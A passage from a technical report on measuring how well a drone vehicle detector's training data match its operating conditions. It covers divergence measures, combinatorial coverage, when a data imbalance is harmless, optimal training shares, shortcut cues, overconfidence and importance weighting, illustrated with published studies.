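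A missing condition therefore makes the KL divergence infinite but adds only its operational share (0.10 for snow) to V². A surplus condition makes V infinite but has little effect on the KL divergence.

KL divergence and V can lead to opposite ratings, as they did for relative altitude. The simulated data filled about 90% of the 100 bins but were concentrated within 500 feet of zero, while the assumed target spread over 2,800 feet on either side. The KL divergence was 1.04, which is a fail, but V was 0.17, which counts as good. Stefani and colleagues attribute the difference to the empty bins, which inflate the KL divergence.

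The good rating may also result from how they calculated V. In their discussion, they describe V as divided by the degrees of freedom (one less than the number of bins) as well as by sample size, and the reported figures fit that description better than the printed formula. They report a V of 0.0013 for the time to closest approach. Under the printed formula, χ² would then be at most 3.3, but a test with 100 bins rejects only when χ² is above 123. With the extra division by 99, χ² could be about 330, which explains the rejection. If they calculated V for altitude in the same way, it would be about 1.7 under the printed formula, and altitude would fail on both measures.

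A team that gets two different ratings should first check for empty bins, rather than average the ratings or pick the milder one. The DLR criterion requires data in every bin before either measure counts, so altitude does not pass, no matter how good its V is. The team should then find which bins contribute most to each measure. For altitude, these were the bins from a few hundred to about 2,000 feet on either side of zero, where the target had many encounters and the simulation produced few.

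The team can then ask whether the system will encounter those conditions or whether the target was too broad, as Stefani and colleagues suspect in this case. If the target is sound, the team should treat the worse rating as a finding, even if the other measure looks good.

### Combinations of conditions

All the comparisons so far, including the DLR criterion, take one factor at a time, so they can't reveal a missing combination such as night over towns.

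One solution is to compare complete combinations of factor values. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this for five factors with two values each, such as clear or adverse weather and highway or urban road, which makes 32 categories. But ten factors with three values each make 59,049 combinations, and most datasets would have no examples of most of them.

Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, limits the problem by looking at only t factors at a time. With t = 2, the same ten factors have 45 pairs of factors and 405 pairs of values. The t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset D is the proportion of all valid combinations of t values that it contains:

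CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

Here Dₜ is the set of combinations in the data, Uₜ is the set of all valid combinations, and the bars denote the number of members in a set. For the drone, the training data contain at most seven of the twelve pairs of lighting and terrain, so coverage is at most 0.58.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to compare two datasets. Set difference coverage is the proportion of the combinations in a target set T that are absent from a source set S:

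SDCCₜ(T \ S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

A lower value is better, and swapping the target and source can change it, as with the KL divergence. With operations as the target and the training data as the source, A has four pairs, all of which appear in training if the few dusk images include some scrub. B has all twelve pairs, and at least five are absent from training, which gives a value of at least 0.42.

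The 0.42 counts every pair equally, whether it occurs for a second or a month of flying, which is Wiesbrock's objection to combinatorial methods. The drone team can answer it by adding up the operational shares of the missing pairs. If light and terrain are independent in operation B and the other seven pairs are present in training, about 27.5% of flight time is spent in combinations missing from the detector's training data. Snow makes up 10% of flight time, night over scrub 10.5% (0.35 × 0.30) and night over towns 7%.

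If light and terrain are not independent, the figure can range from 10% (if all the night flying is over desert) to 45% (if all of it is over scrub and towns). A better estimate of where the night flights go would help this team more than a better estimate of how many there are.

DLR's simulations show that a dataset can look well filled yet cover few combinations of values. A companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), divided altitude, vertical speed and time to closest approach into 192,000 combinations of bins. The 1.97 million rows covered 6,455 of them, or 3.4%.

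Many of the other combinations do not matter, because an aircraft 1,400 feet above another can't collide with it five seconds later. Removing such cases, and those in which the aircraft are already moving apart, left 76,416 combinations. Coverage then fell to 2.6%, because many of the covered combinations were also removed. The low figures are no surprise, since nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The list of missing combinations is more useful, because the team can turn it into new scenarios.

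### Aircraft in northern and southern California

A study of satellite images provides evidence that missing combinations can accompany a drop in performance. The task was to decide whether a 20-by-20-pixel colour image shows an aircraft. The dataset has 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. Across both regions, 8,000 images show an aircraft.

The only recorded condition was location, so the researchers computed twelve other factors from the pixels: the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They divided each factor into three bins. Pairing each bin with each label, "plane" or "no plane", gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

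Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues report in *ATTL* that the southern images contained 60 of the 72 pairs and the northern images 67, although the southern set was about twice as large. Eight of the 67 northern pairs were absent from the south (0.12), while only one of the 60 southern pairs was absent from the north (0.02). A model trained on southern images was right on 98% of southern validation images and 92.19% of northern ones. The researchers saw no such drop when they trained a model on northern images and tested it on southern ones.

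Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, list the eight missing pairs, all of which involve aircraft. The southern set had no aircraft in the darkest bins for red, green, blue or brightness, and none in the highest bins for the variance of red, blue, hue or brightness. This list is more useful than the figure of 0.12 because it shows what kind of image to collect.

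The result supports the idea that direction matters, but it comes from one dataset and one pair of regions. The eight missing pairs probably reflect fewer than eight separate problems, because an aircraft in a dark image will often fall in the lowest bin for red, green, blue and brightness at once.

The researchers then added some northern images to the southern training set. They chose images with combinations absent from the south and compared the results with adding the same number of random northern images. In the 2020 slides by Cody and colleagues, adding 146 chosen images raised accuracy on the remaining northern images from about 93% to 96%, while adding random ones raised it to 95%. A broader rule, which did not require every combination to include the label, selected 157 images. Adding these raised accuracy to 97%, compared with 95% for random images.

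The published version averaged three training runs for each selection and started from the baseline of 92.19%:

| Images added | Accuracy with chosen images | Accuracy with random images |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 94.22% | 94.12% |
| 240 | 95.14% | 94.41% |
| 395 | 96.47% | 94.90% |
| 758 | 96.49% | 95.36% |
| 879 | 97.08% | 96.15% |

With 150 images, the results of the individual runs overlapped, so they did not confirm the early advantage at about that number. With 395, every run with chosen images beat every run with random ones, and the average for the chosen images was higher than the average with 879 random images.

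Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. Images used for training were removed from the test set, so the models trained on chosen images were not tested on the unusual images, while the models trained on random images were tested on most of them. With 395 images, the unusual ones made up about 3.6% of the latter models' test. If those models classified only about 53% of the unusual images correctly, the easier test would explain the whole advantage of the chosen images. Holding back some unusual images for a test shared by all the models would have settled the question. The results still show that a few hundred images from the new region help, since even random ones raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

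### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tested the same measure under more controlled conditions. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. Each image had four factors:

- the digit itself
- whether the digit contains a closed loop
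- how much ink it has, in four bins
- its region in a map of the images produced by an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them

| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs absent from the rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
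| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

The drone team would use the last column, which takes the new conditions as the target. It stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%. Accuracy instead tracks the reverse difference, the proportion of training pairs that no longer occur in the test. This is a problem for the method, because that difference mainly shows that the new images are less varied. For the drone, it would be 43% for operation A, which has no urban or night flying, and zero for operation B, so the safe operation would appear to be the dangerous one.

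The correlation between coverage and error also depended on the autoencoder map. The researchers found no correlation when they left the map out, because rotating a digit doesn't change its loop or the amount of ink.

The forward difference did help identify difficult images within each rotation. At 30 degrees, the network recognised 51% of the images with at least one new pair and 76% of the others. At 45 degrees, the figures were 18% and 49%. However, the network also failed on many images without new pairs. At 60 degrees, almost 80% of the images contained only pairs that occur in training, and the network recognised just 31% of those images.

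The retraining results were less encouraging than in California. At 60, 75 and 90 degrees, further training on only the images with new pairs brought no improvement, and mixing those images into a random sample made the sample less effective. Sampling more broadly from the regions of the map that contained them did help. A team filling a gap should therefore collect ordinary images of the missing condition as well as extreme ones.

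In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) compared the coverage of correctly and incorrectly classified samples in six further datasets, on subjects ranging from wine to breast cancer. They again used the reverse difference because it had correlated more strongly with error. They found a difference in nearly every case, but its size varied greatly between datasets.

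The sizes of the groups may explain part of it. An accurate model makes few errors, so the group of errors is small, and a small group will leave more training combinations unmatched than a large one, whatever it contains. For the drone, set difference coverage is best used to find missing combinations, not to predict the error rate.

### Factors that nobody recorded

The digits also illustrate a limit of every comparison in this section. Only rotation changed, and it was not among the recorded factors, so the upright and rotated sets would have looked almost alike without the autoencoder map.

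The drone team could have the same problem. Its images might match operation B in lighting, terrain and every combination of the two, yet all show clear air. If the drone later flies through dust, both divergences would still be zero, because the metadata has no column for dust.

Image embeddings, which DataEval's coverage tool also uses, can reveal differences that nobody thought to record. Cody, Adams and colleagues used them to compare the California images. On average, the distance between the southern and northern sets was hardly larger than the distance between parts of the southern set. But this average hid a small group of unusual northern aircraft, which the model missed and which were clearly further from the southern images than the aircraft it found.

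In the digits study, the map and the recorded factors worked best together, because the exact combinations added detail that the map lacked. The researchers also treated every image in a region as unfamiliar if the region contained any new pair. At 45 degrees, accuracy was 39% on the unfamiliar images and 55% on the rest, a much smaller gap than the one between 18% and 49%. At 75 and 90 degrees, the network did slightly better on the supposedly unfamiliar images.

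Better embeddings may help. Cody and Freeman tested three that keep different classes far apart, using combinations of two, three and four factors for each of the six datasets, which makes 18 cases. The best of the three embeddings separated correct from incorrect classifications better than the original features in ten cases, equally well in five and worse in three. The three worse cases all came from a dataset on rice grains.

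To use embeddings, the drone team needs images from the operation, for example from trial flights. Someone can then look at the operational images that lie furthest from any training image. If most of them show dust, the team can add dust as a condition factor, label both sets for it and repeat the comparison. A small distance is weaker evidence that the conditions match, because a network trained on other kinds of pictures may place a dusty road and a clear one close together.

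## When an imbalance shared with operations is harmless

The drone's training images score only 0.05 for lighting and 0.11 for terrain, yet their shares of each lighting and terrain type are nearly the same as in operation A, the patrols along a desert road. DataEval's developers say such a shared imbalance may not matter, but they don't explain why.

### The argument for leaving the data uneven

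The argument has four steps:

1. Training looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training images. If condition c has the training share Q(c) and the model's error rate there is e(c), that average is Σ Q(c) e(c).
2. In operation, the average error is Σ P(c) e(c), where P(c) is the operational share.
3. If P and Q are the same, the two sums are the same, so training already aims at the error that matters in operation.
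4. Neither sum contains the distance from an even spread, so a low diversity score is not a defect in itself.

Suppose the team has improved its detector, which now misses 4% of vehicles by day, 8% at dusk and 40% at night. In operation A, with 96% day and 4% dusk, it misses

0.96 × 4% + 0.04 × 8% = 4.16%

A test with equal numbers of day, dusk and night images would give 17.3%, but nobody plans to fly an operation like that. If the team halved the night error, the result for A would still be 4.16%. Even if late take-offs put 0.7% of the flight time into darkness, the drone would miss only about 4.4%. (Operation B, with 35% night, is a different matter.)

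The argument is sound, but it depends on assuming that every miss is equally serious and that the detector's error rate in each condition is the same in operation as in training. The second assumption requires enough images of each condition. The images and labels within each condition must also match between training and operation, not only the share of each condition.

### What evening out can cost

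Balancing the lighting data by adding images would take 18,500 new ones, and the night images among them would not help in operation A. Keeping the total at 10,000 and replacing day images with night images would leave the detector with fewer examples of daylight, the condition in which it does 96% of its work.

Adding data can also make a system worse where it is used. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. They measured how well models predicted patient deaths by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who died than to one who survived. For one hospital, a simple model trained on the hospital's own records reached an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, while adding records from the three least similar hospitals instead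 lowered it to 0.826.

These are small differences for a test with 400 patients, most of whom survived. The effect also depended on the model. For another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with the least similar data. The researchers' method of measuring similarity is more useful for the drone team. They trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and treated the hospitals as dissimilar if this was easy. That measure correlated modestly with the change in performance (−0.30), whereas differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not correlate significantly with it. Recorded factors may therefore be a poor guide to which outside data will help.

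Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *DataS^3*. For each of 20 places of use, they trained one model on all available data and another on a much smaller subset chosen using knowledge of that place, such as its location. The model trained on the subset was better in 18 of the 20.

One of their tasks, finding fish in underwater images, resembles the drone's because it is also object detection and the light and background change from place to place. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. The detector scored 0.32 in the Pacific when trained on all 841,000 images and 0.45 when trained on 152,000 Pacific images. In the eastern Atlantic, just 6,000 local images raised the score from 0.32 to 0.39. In the other two waters, the gain was only 0.01.

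The largest gains are less relevant to the drone, which has to find the same vehicles everywhere. In Surrey, Canada, a street-tree classifier's accuracy rose from 35% to 86% when it was trained only on local images. Just removing the kinds of tree that don't occur in the test raised accuracy to 67%, so a large part of the gain had nothing to do with local conditions. Knowledge of the place also mattered. An automatic method that chose training images for their similarity to sample images from the site did worse than the full dataset in all four waters.

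Added data can do a different kind of harm if its source is linked to the label. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues combined chest X-rays from pairs of hospitals and trained networks to recognise diseases. They sorted the test images into four groups, sick and healthy at each hospital, and measured accuracy in the group where the network did worst. In 47 of 108 cases (43%), this accuracy was lower for a network trained on both hospitals than for one trained on the first hospital alone, even though two of the four groups came from the added hospital.

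The likely cause is a shortcut. If a disease is more common at one hospital, a network can use signs of the hospital as evidence of the disease. Such signs are easy to find. A network could identify which of four hospitals an X-ray came from 73% of the time, using a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where this shortcut gives the right answer and fell in the others.

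Compton and colleagues then removed images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This improved 45 of the 47 cases, but only 33 of them did better than with a single hospital.

This supports leaving data alone less than it may seem to, because the study measured error in the worst of four groups across two hospitals, not average error at the original hospital. As Compton and colleagues note, Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that combining data from two hospitals raised average accuracy across both. For the drone, the study is mainly a warning about borrowed images. If another unit supplies night images from a different camera, and nearly all of them show trucks, the model can learn to associate the look of that camera's images with trucks. Night images from the team's own drone, with the usual mix of vehicles, carry less of this risk.

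Evening out the groups in training data can also have no effect. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained networks that had already learned a task, using eleven datasets of equal size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A network for chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether this further training included only older patients or none. However, a network for skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training left that source out.

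They explain the difference by how far apart the original network places the two groups in its embedding space. Suppose that, among images with the same label, the total variation distance between the groups' embeddings is at most ε. Then for any two classifiers built on those embeddings,

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If day and night vehicles have nearly the same embeddings, ε is small, and changing the share of night images can't improve night performance much unless it also changes overall performance. If the embeddings are far apart, the share may matter. The drone team can measure this distance before paying for flights if it has some night images.

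Lighting probably matters for the drone. In the experiments, properties of the image, such as the angle of an X-ray, generally separated groups more than patients' age or sex did. When the researchers adapted two large radiology models, balancing the imaging properties raised accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing sex or ethnicity had little effect. All the tasks were classifications with two answers, so the result may not fully apply to a detector.

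### Rare conditions with costly errors

Operation C has exactly the same shares of light and terrain as the training data, so by the four-step argument its imbalance should be harmless. The average error looks good too:

0.95 × 4% + 0.04 × 8% + 0.01 × 40% = 4.52%

But the detector still misses 40% of vehicles at night. Night adds only 0.4 percentage points to the average miss rate because the drone rarely flies then. Training gives this error little weight, since a small improvement by day lowers the average as much as a large one at night.

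If errors differ in cost, the quantity that matters is the expected cost,

Σ P(c) k(c) e(c)

where k(c) is the cost of a miss in condition c. Suppose the drone guards a camp, and a missed vehicle at night costs 50 times as much as one by day or at dusk because the guards are unlikely to see it themselves. With the cost of a daytime miss as the unit, the contributions per vehicle are

- day: 0.95 × 1 × 0.04 = 0.038
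- dusk: 0.04 × 1 × 0.08 = 0.0032
- night: 0.01 × 50 × 0.40 = 0.2

Night then accounts for about 83% of the expected cost, although it is 1% of the operation. Halving the night error would lower the average error by 0.2 points and the expected cost by 41%.

The factor of 50 is an assumption, and the customer has to supply the real one. The team can also calculate how large the factor must be for night to matter. Night accounts for half of the expected loss once a night miss is about ten times as bad as any other miss. The shared imbalance may be acceptable if the customer is sure that the true factor is two or three, but it isn't safe to call it harmless if nobody can rule out a factor of ten.

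Some requirements make a cost estimate unnecessary. If the customer requires the drone to find at least 70% of vehicles in any light, the detector fails in operation C, because it finds only 60% at night. The average of 4.52% is irrelevant to that requirement.

### Matching shares with too few images

Even a training set that matches operations exactly may have too few images of a rare condition, and neither the diversity score nor the density ratio shows this. *DataS^3* includes an example of a local dataset that was too small, from a task of predicting a car's steering angle from camera images. In Holland Village, a district of Singapore, a model trained on the 4,600 local images had a mean squared error of 0.049, while a model trained on all 100,000 images had an error of 0.021. In the other three districts, which had between 7,000 and 20,000 local images, the local data gave the better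 model. The districts differ in more than their number of images, so these figures don't show how many local images are enough.

Shen and colleagues found that, at one hospital, a model trained on another hospital's records had an AUC 0.06 higher than one trained on the hospital's own. Only 1.9% of the first hospital's patients died, so 1,500 of its records would include fewer than 30 deaths, which may be too few to learn from. The other hospital's records matched the first hospital's patients less well but probably contained more deaths.

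Small counts also make the test imprecise, because only 20 of the drone team's 2,000 held-out images show night. With one vehicle per image, a 40% miss rate at night means 8 misses out of 20, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 19% to 64%. Across that range, night would account for 70% to 89% of the expected cost in the cost example.

### Shortcuts that operations share

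A shared imbalance can include a dependence between a condition and the label. Suppose the detector also has to tell trucks from cars, and that in both the training images and the patrols of operation A, every vehicle in the scrub is a truck because the only track there leads to a quarry. Labeling every vehicle in the scrub a truck is then always correct, so using terrain as a clue lowers the detector's error in operation.

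Then the quarry closes, and half of the vehicles on the track are now cars. The drone still spends 92% of its time over desert and 8% over scrub, so the density ratios for terrain remain close to 1. If vehicles are divided between desert and scrub in the same proportions as flight time, the detector now gives the wrong type for about 4% of all vehicles. Only comparing combinations of terrain and vehicle type would reveal the change.

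DataEval distinguishes dependences that come from how people collected the data from those that belong to the task. The team can remove the first kind by collecting the missing combinations, in this case cars in the scrub. For the second, the developers advise the team to acknowledge the dependence and allow for it when interpreting the system's performance. A dependence that belongs to the task can stop doing so when operations change, as the link between scrub and trucks did when the quarry closed.

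Shared daylight is therefore a better reason to call an imbalance harmless than a shared shortcut is. The crews can keep the drone's flights in daylight by following their schedule, but they can't control who drives through the scrub. A few images of cars in the scrub, even if none drive there now, would reduce the detector's reliance on terrain and let the team test for that reliance.

### Why the best training shares can differ from the operational ones

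The four-step argument shows that a matching training set aims at the right error. It does not show that a matching set reaches the lowest error for a given number of images. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, examined this with a model of how a group's error depends on the data. For group g, with nᵍ images out of a total of n, the error is approximately

eᵍ = σᵍ² (nᵍ)⁻ᵖ + τᵍ² n⁻𐞥 + δᵍ

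The first term falls as the number of images of the group increases. The second falls as the total number of images increases, because images of other groups help too. The last term is the error that remains however much data there is. The exponents p and q determine how fast the first two terms fall. For the drone, the groups could be day, dusk and night.

If the total n is fixed, only the first term depends on how the team divides the images. At the best division, moving one image from one group to another brings no further gain, so an extra image must reduce the operational error equally in every group. With operational share Pᵍ and training share Qᵍ, this means that

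Pᵍ σᵍ² / (Qᵍ)ᵖ⁺¹

has the same value for every group, which gives

Qᵍ ∝ (Pᵍ σᵍ²)^(1/(p+1))

Because p is positive, the power 1/(p+1) is below 1 and shrinks the differences between groups. If σ is the same for all groups, a rare group should get more than its operational share, though still less than a common group. This is because errors fall steeply with the first few images and slowly after that. The 101st night image lowers the error rate at night more than the 9,501st day image lowers it by day, and up to a point this outweighs the rarity of night.

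The next table applies the formula to operation C, with the same σ in every light. The last two columns show the part of the error that depends on the division, scaled so that it equals 100 for a training set that matches operations.

| Exponent p | Best shares (day / dusk / night) | Error with the best shares | Error with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% / 15.7% / 7.8% | 54 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 85.5% / 10.4% / 4.1% | 94 | 136 |
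| 0.2 | 91.4% / 6.5% / 2.1% | 99.7 | 117 |

In all three rows, the best night share is above 1% but far below a third. A set with equal shares is no better than one that matches operations, and is clearly worse for the two lower exponents. So if every miss is equally serious, the model supports a moderate surplus of night images but not an even spread.

The benefit depends heavily on p. Rolf and colleagues estimated p at about 0.5 for pictures of animals and vehicles, and 0.13 to 0.20 for skin lesions. At such values, the best shares hardly reduce the average error, though the night error can still change a lot. If the detector's errors came entirely from the first term with p = 0.5, raising the number of night images from 100 to 411, as in the second row, would halve the night miss rate to about 20% but lower the average in operation C only from 4.5% to 4.4%.

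In the experiments with animals and vehicles, the overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images. Between these limits it changed little, although the errors for the separate groups varied considerably. A team can therefore favour a rare condition to some extent without raising the overall error much.

To account for the severity of misses, the team can multiply each operational share in the formula by the severity of a miss in that condition. If a night miss is 50 times as severe as a day or dusk miss and p = 0.5, the best shares for operation C are 56% day, 7% dusk and 37% night, even though the drone spends 1% of its time in the dark.

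However, the formula is a poor basis for exact targets. Rolf and colleagues tried to estimate how best to split a set of 40,000 book reviews between two genres to minimize error in the worse-off genre. Using ten pilot samples of 5,000 reviews, they got estimates of one genre's best share that ranged from almost zero to 82%. The theory also assumes the same exponent for every group, but the exponents they estimated often differed between groups.

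### Matched and mismatched training

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the result about rare groups. It considers a student whose exam will be 90% European and 10% Chinese history. If the error in each subject is inversely proportional to study time, the best split of that time is 75/25, which reduces the expected error by 20% compared with a 90/10 split. If the error falls with the square root of study time, the best split is about 81/19 and reduces it by only 3%.

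They also prove that, for three or more unrelated skills, almost every test has some mismatched training mix that gives better results than the matched one, provided training affects performance on at least one skill. They then trained a small language model to carry out chains of simple operations on digits, some of which were much rarer than others in the test. When 30% of the training data sampled all operations equally often, the model needed less than half as much data to reach the same error as it did with the matched mix.

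Earlier experiments show that a mismatch chosen without such a calculation usually doesn't help. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, showed that training on a different distribution can give a lower error regardless of what the model has to learn. The experiments, detailed in González's thesis *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning* (2015), paired 31 distributions of a single input variable, using one for training and the other for testing. In a classification task, mismatched training gave a lower error than matched training in most runs for 14% of the pairings. In a regression task, where the model predicts a number, it did so for 21%.

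The gains can also be tiny. In the thesis's worked example, mismatched training lowers the error from 1.0440 to 1.0429 times the noise variance, a reduction of 0.1%.

Medvedev and colleagues prove that some mismatch nearly always works better than matching operational conditions, which is compatible with González's finding that most of the mismatches in the simulations did not. For example, adding a few hundred night images to the drone's training data may improve its performance in operation C, even though the present night share of 1% would be harmfully low for a drone that flies mostly at night.

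*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar position on practical grounds. It contains recommendations for critical systems, written for a French working group with members from the rail, aerospace and car industries. It requires test data to be strictly representative, because the test has to estimate how the system will perform in operation. It does not require this of training data, in which developers may include difficult or critical situations, such as an aircraft's take-offs and landings, far more often than they occur in use. The training data must still cover the operational domain as fully as possible.

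The standard is, by its own description, a work in progress and cites no experiments for this distinction, but the theory supports it. The training set can have whatever proportions produce a good detector. Because the test set is used to measure accurately how the detector performs in a particular operation, its proportions have to match that operation's.

A strictly representative test would have too few night images, like the 20 in the example. The team can collect more, calculate the miss rate separately for each lighting condition, and weight the results by the operational shares. With 400 night images instead of 20, the confidence interval around a 40% miss rate narrows to about 35% to 45%, and the weighted average still describes operation C.

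### A checklist for calling a shared imbalance harmless

The team can probably justify the claim for operation A once it has checked that 400 dusk images are enough. It can't do so for operation C if a night miss costs 50 times as much as any other. In general, the claim needs the following:

- **Matching conditions:** the operational shares come from evidence, and the training data have similar shares of every condition and combination that the system will meet.
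- **Acceptable errors in each condition:** no rare condition has an error rate that the customer would reject or accounts for a large part of the expected cost.
- **Enough examples:** each condition has enough images, from enough separate flights, to train the system and to test it.
- **Stable links to the label:** the system doesn't rely on a link between condition and label that could change without anyone noticing.
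- **A named operation:** the claim applies to one operation, and somebody checks whether its conditions change.

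## Why training data narrower than operations leads to failures

Operation B, with flights at all hours over a mixed region, fails the first item on the checklist. Night is far more common there than in the training data, and the training data contain no snow. This mismatch is a real risk because of how training handles conditions that are rare or absent in its data.

### Behaviour that training leaves open

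Snow has a training share of zero, so errors over snow add nothing to the average training error, Σ Q(c) e(c). Suppose the team trains the detector twice with different random starting values. Both versions miss 4% of vehicles by day, 8% at dusk and 40% at night, but over snow one misses 10% and the other 70%. They have the same training error and, because the held-out images contain no snow either, the same held-out results, so the team can't tell which version to use.

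A detector's behavior over snow depends on the network's design, its starting values and how well the features it learned over sand happen to work on snow. The detector may work well, but its training data give no assurance that it will.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs an extreme case from points on a line. Training points, all labelled 0, alternate at tiny intervals with operational points, all labelled 1. The model can only choose a threshold, labelling everything below it 1 and everything above it 0. A threshold at the bottom of the line gets every training point right and nearly every operational point wrong, although each operational point has training points right beside it. Real images are an easier case, since a truck on snow has much in common with a truck on sand. Still, the example shows that a good training score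 and a small distance between the two sets of data are not enough to guarantee good performance in operation.

Experiments also suggest that models are less constrained outside their training data. Independently trained models often agree on familiar data and disagree on unfamiliar data. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to detect unfamiliar data for models that make predictions from tables. The method briefly retrains the last part of a model to stay correct on some familiar, labelled rows while contradicting its own first predictions on a new batch. If the new batch resembles the familiar data, these aims conflict and errors on the familiar rows stay high. If the batch is different enough, the model can reverse its predictions there with little effect on its performance on the familiar rows.

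Nguyen and colleagues measured this conflict directly on ten datasets and found it weaker under shifted conditions in nine. Their proof covers only extreme shifts, and the data are mostly tabular, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be for a drone detector.

### Cues that work only in the training conditions

In the drone's training images, a vehicle is usually a dark shape on pale ground with a hard shadow beside it. A detector can find most of these vehicles by their contrast and shadow, without learning to recognise wheels, windscreens or outlines. Both kinds of cue lower the training error, but contrast and shadow are simpler and may be easier to learn.

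Sand fills the training images both with and without vehicles, so sand alone does not indicate whether a vehicle is present. But a model can learn to rely on contrast with the sand or a hard shadow, because in training these cues are right almost as often as cues that work anywhere. The model can then miss vehicles on dark asphalt, where the contrast shrinks, or at night, when the shadow disappears. It can also raise false alarms in towns, where sheds and rubbish containers have hard shadows too.

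A few images of other conditions do little to stop a detector from relying on such a cue. If the cue fails on all 200 urban images, it still works on the other 98%, so replacing it would improve the detector's average performance in training only slightly. A network with enough capacity may even keep the cue for desert images and memorise the 200 exceptions.

The background becomes a more direct shortcut when it is correlated with one class, as with the trucks in the scrub or the X-rays from different hospitals. The best-known military example is a tank classifier that supposedly learned to recognise the tanks' surroundings. *Incident 29*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the story as potentially apocryphal. The X-ray experiments by Compton and colleagues are much better evidence.

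### High confidence in unfamiliar conditions

A detector's confidence is also a product of its training. For a yes-or-no decision, a network typically computes a score z and converts it into a confidence of

1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts a model's scores to suit the training images, but nothing corrects the scores for other conditions. Under those conditions the scores can become more extreme, because the cues they depend on take values that never occurred in training.

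Suppose the detector treats a missing shadow as evidence of bare ground. By day, it might give an empty patch of desert a score of 2 for "no vehicle", or 88% confidence. At night there are no shadows, so the score could rise to 4, or 98%, even with a truck in the patch. This error is hard to notice because a detector normally draws boxes only around the things it finds. The operator sees an unmarked picture whether the patch is empty or the detector has missed a truck.

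*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021) describes an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program, drawing on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson. The program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in slanting views from one sensor. It then searched for several missiles in views from a second sensor, taken from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time, although by its own estimate it was right 90% of the time.

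Simpson attributed the failure to training on the wrong data. This is plausible, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and Defense One reports no result after retraining. The case is good evidence that confidence can stay high when accuracy collapses, but it does not show which of the three changes caused the collapse. Simpson did not mention changes in weather or terrain.

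### From 4.5% in the test to 17% in operation B

The held-out test doesn't reveal the problem, even when the detector's miss rate in each lighting condition is the same in the test as in operation. The next table shows how many percentage points each lighting condition adds to the overall miss rate.

| Light | Miss rate | Share of test | Adds to test result | Share of B | Adds to result in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
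| Day | 4% | 95% | 3.8 | 55% | 2.2 |
| Dusk | 8% | 4% | 0.3 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Night | 40% | 1% | 0.4 | 35% | 14.0 |
| Total | | | 4.5 | | 17.0 |

The detector would miss nearly four times as many vehicles in operation B as in the test. *Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019), an overview of reliable machine learning, recommends measuring performance separately for each group of interest. For the drone, each slice of the test set is one such group.

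Separate measurements would explain the 17%, but the figure is itself an assumption for part of operation B. It applies the miss rate for each light to every kind of terrain, although the team has no images of snow and none of scrub or towns at night. If light and terrain are independent, those combinations make up 27.5% of flight time. The other 72.5% contributes 8.3 percentage points to the miss rate:

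0.495 × 4% + 0.09 × 8% + 0.14 × 40% = 8.3%

The three shares are day without snow, dusk without snow, and night over desert. The detector could miss none or all of the vehicles in the remaining 27.5%, or any number in between, so we can conclude from the test results only that the overall miss rate in B is between about 8% and 36%.

### Weighting a rare condition

The team has 100 images of night and none of snow, and this difference determines what it can do without new data. For night, it can make the existing images count for more. This method, importance weighting, multiplies the loss ℓᵢ of each training image, a measure of how wrong the detector is on it, by w(cᵢ), the density ratio of its condition:

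(1/n) Σ w(cᵢ) ℓᵢ

The average then estimates the operational loss instead of the training loss, because the training shares cancel:

Σ Q(c) × [P(c) / Q(c)] × e(c) = Σ P(c) e(c)

For lighting in operation B, the weights are 0.58 for day, 2.5 for dusk and 35 for night, so one night image counts as much as 60 day images. The weighted average has the right proportions, but over a third of it comes from 100 images, so it is sensitive to what those images happen to show.

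The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision. It is roughly the number of equally weighted images that would give an equally precise average:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

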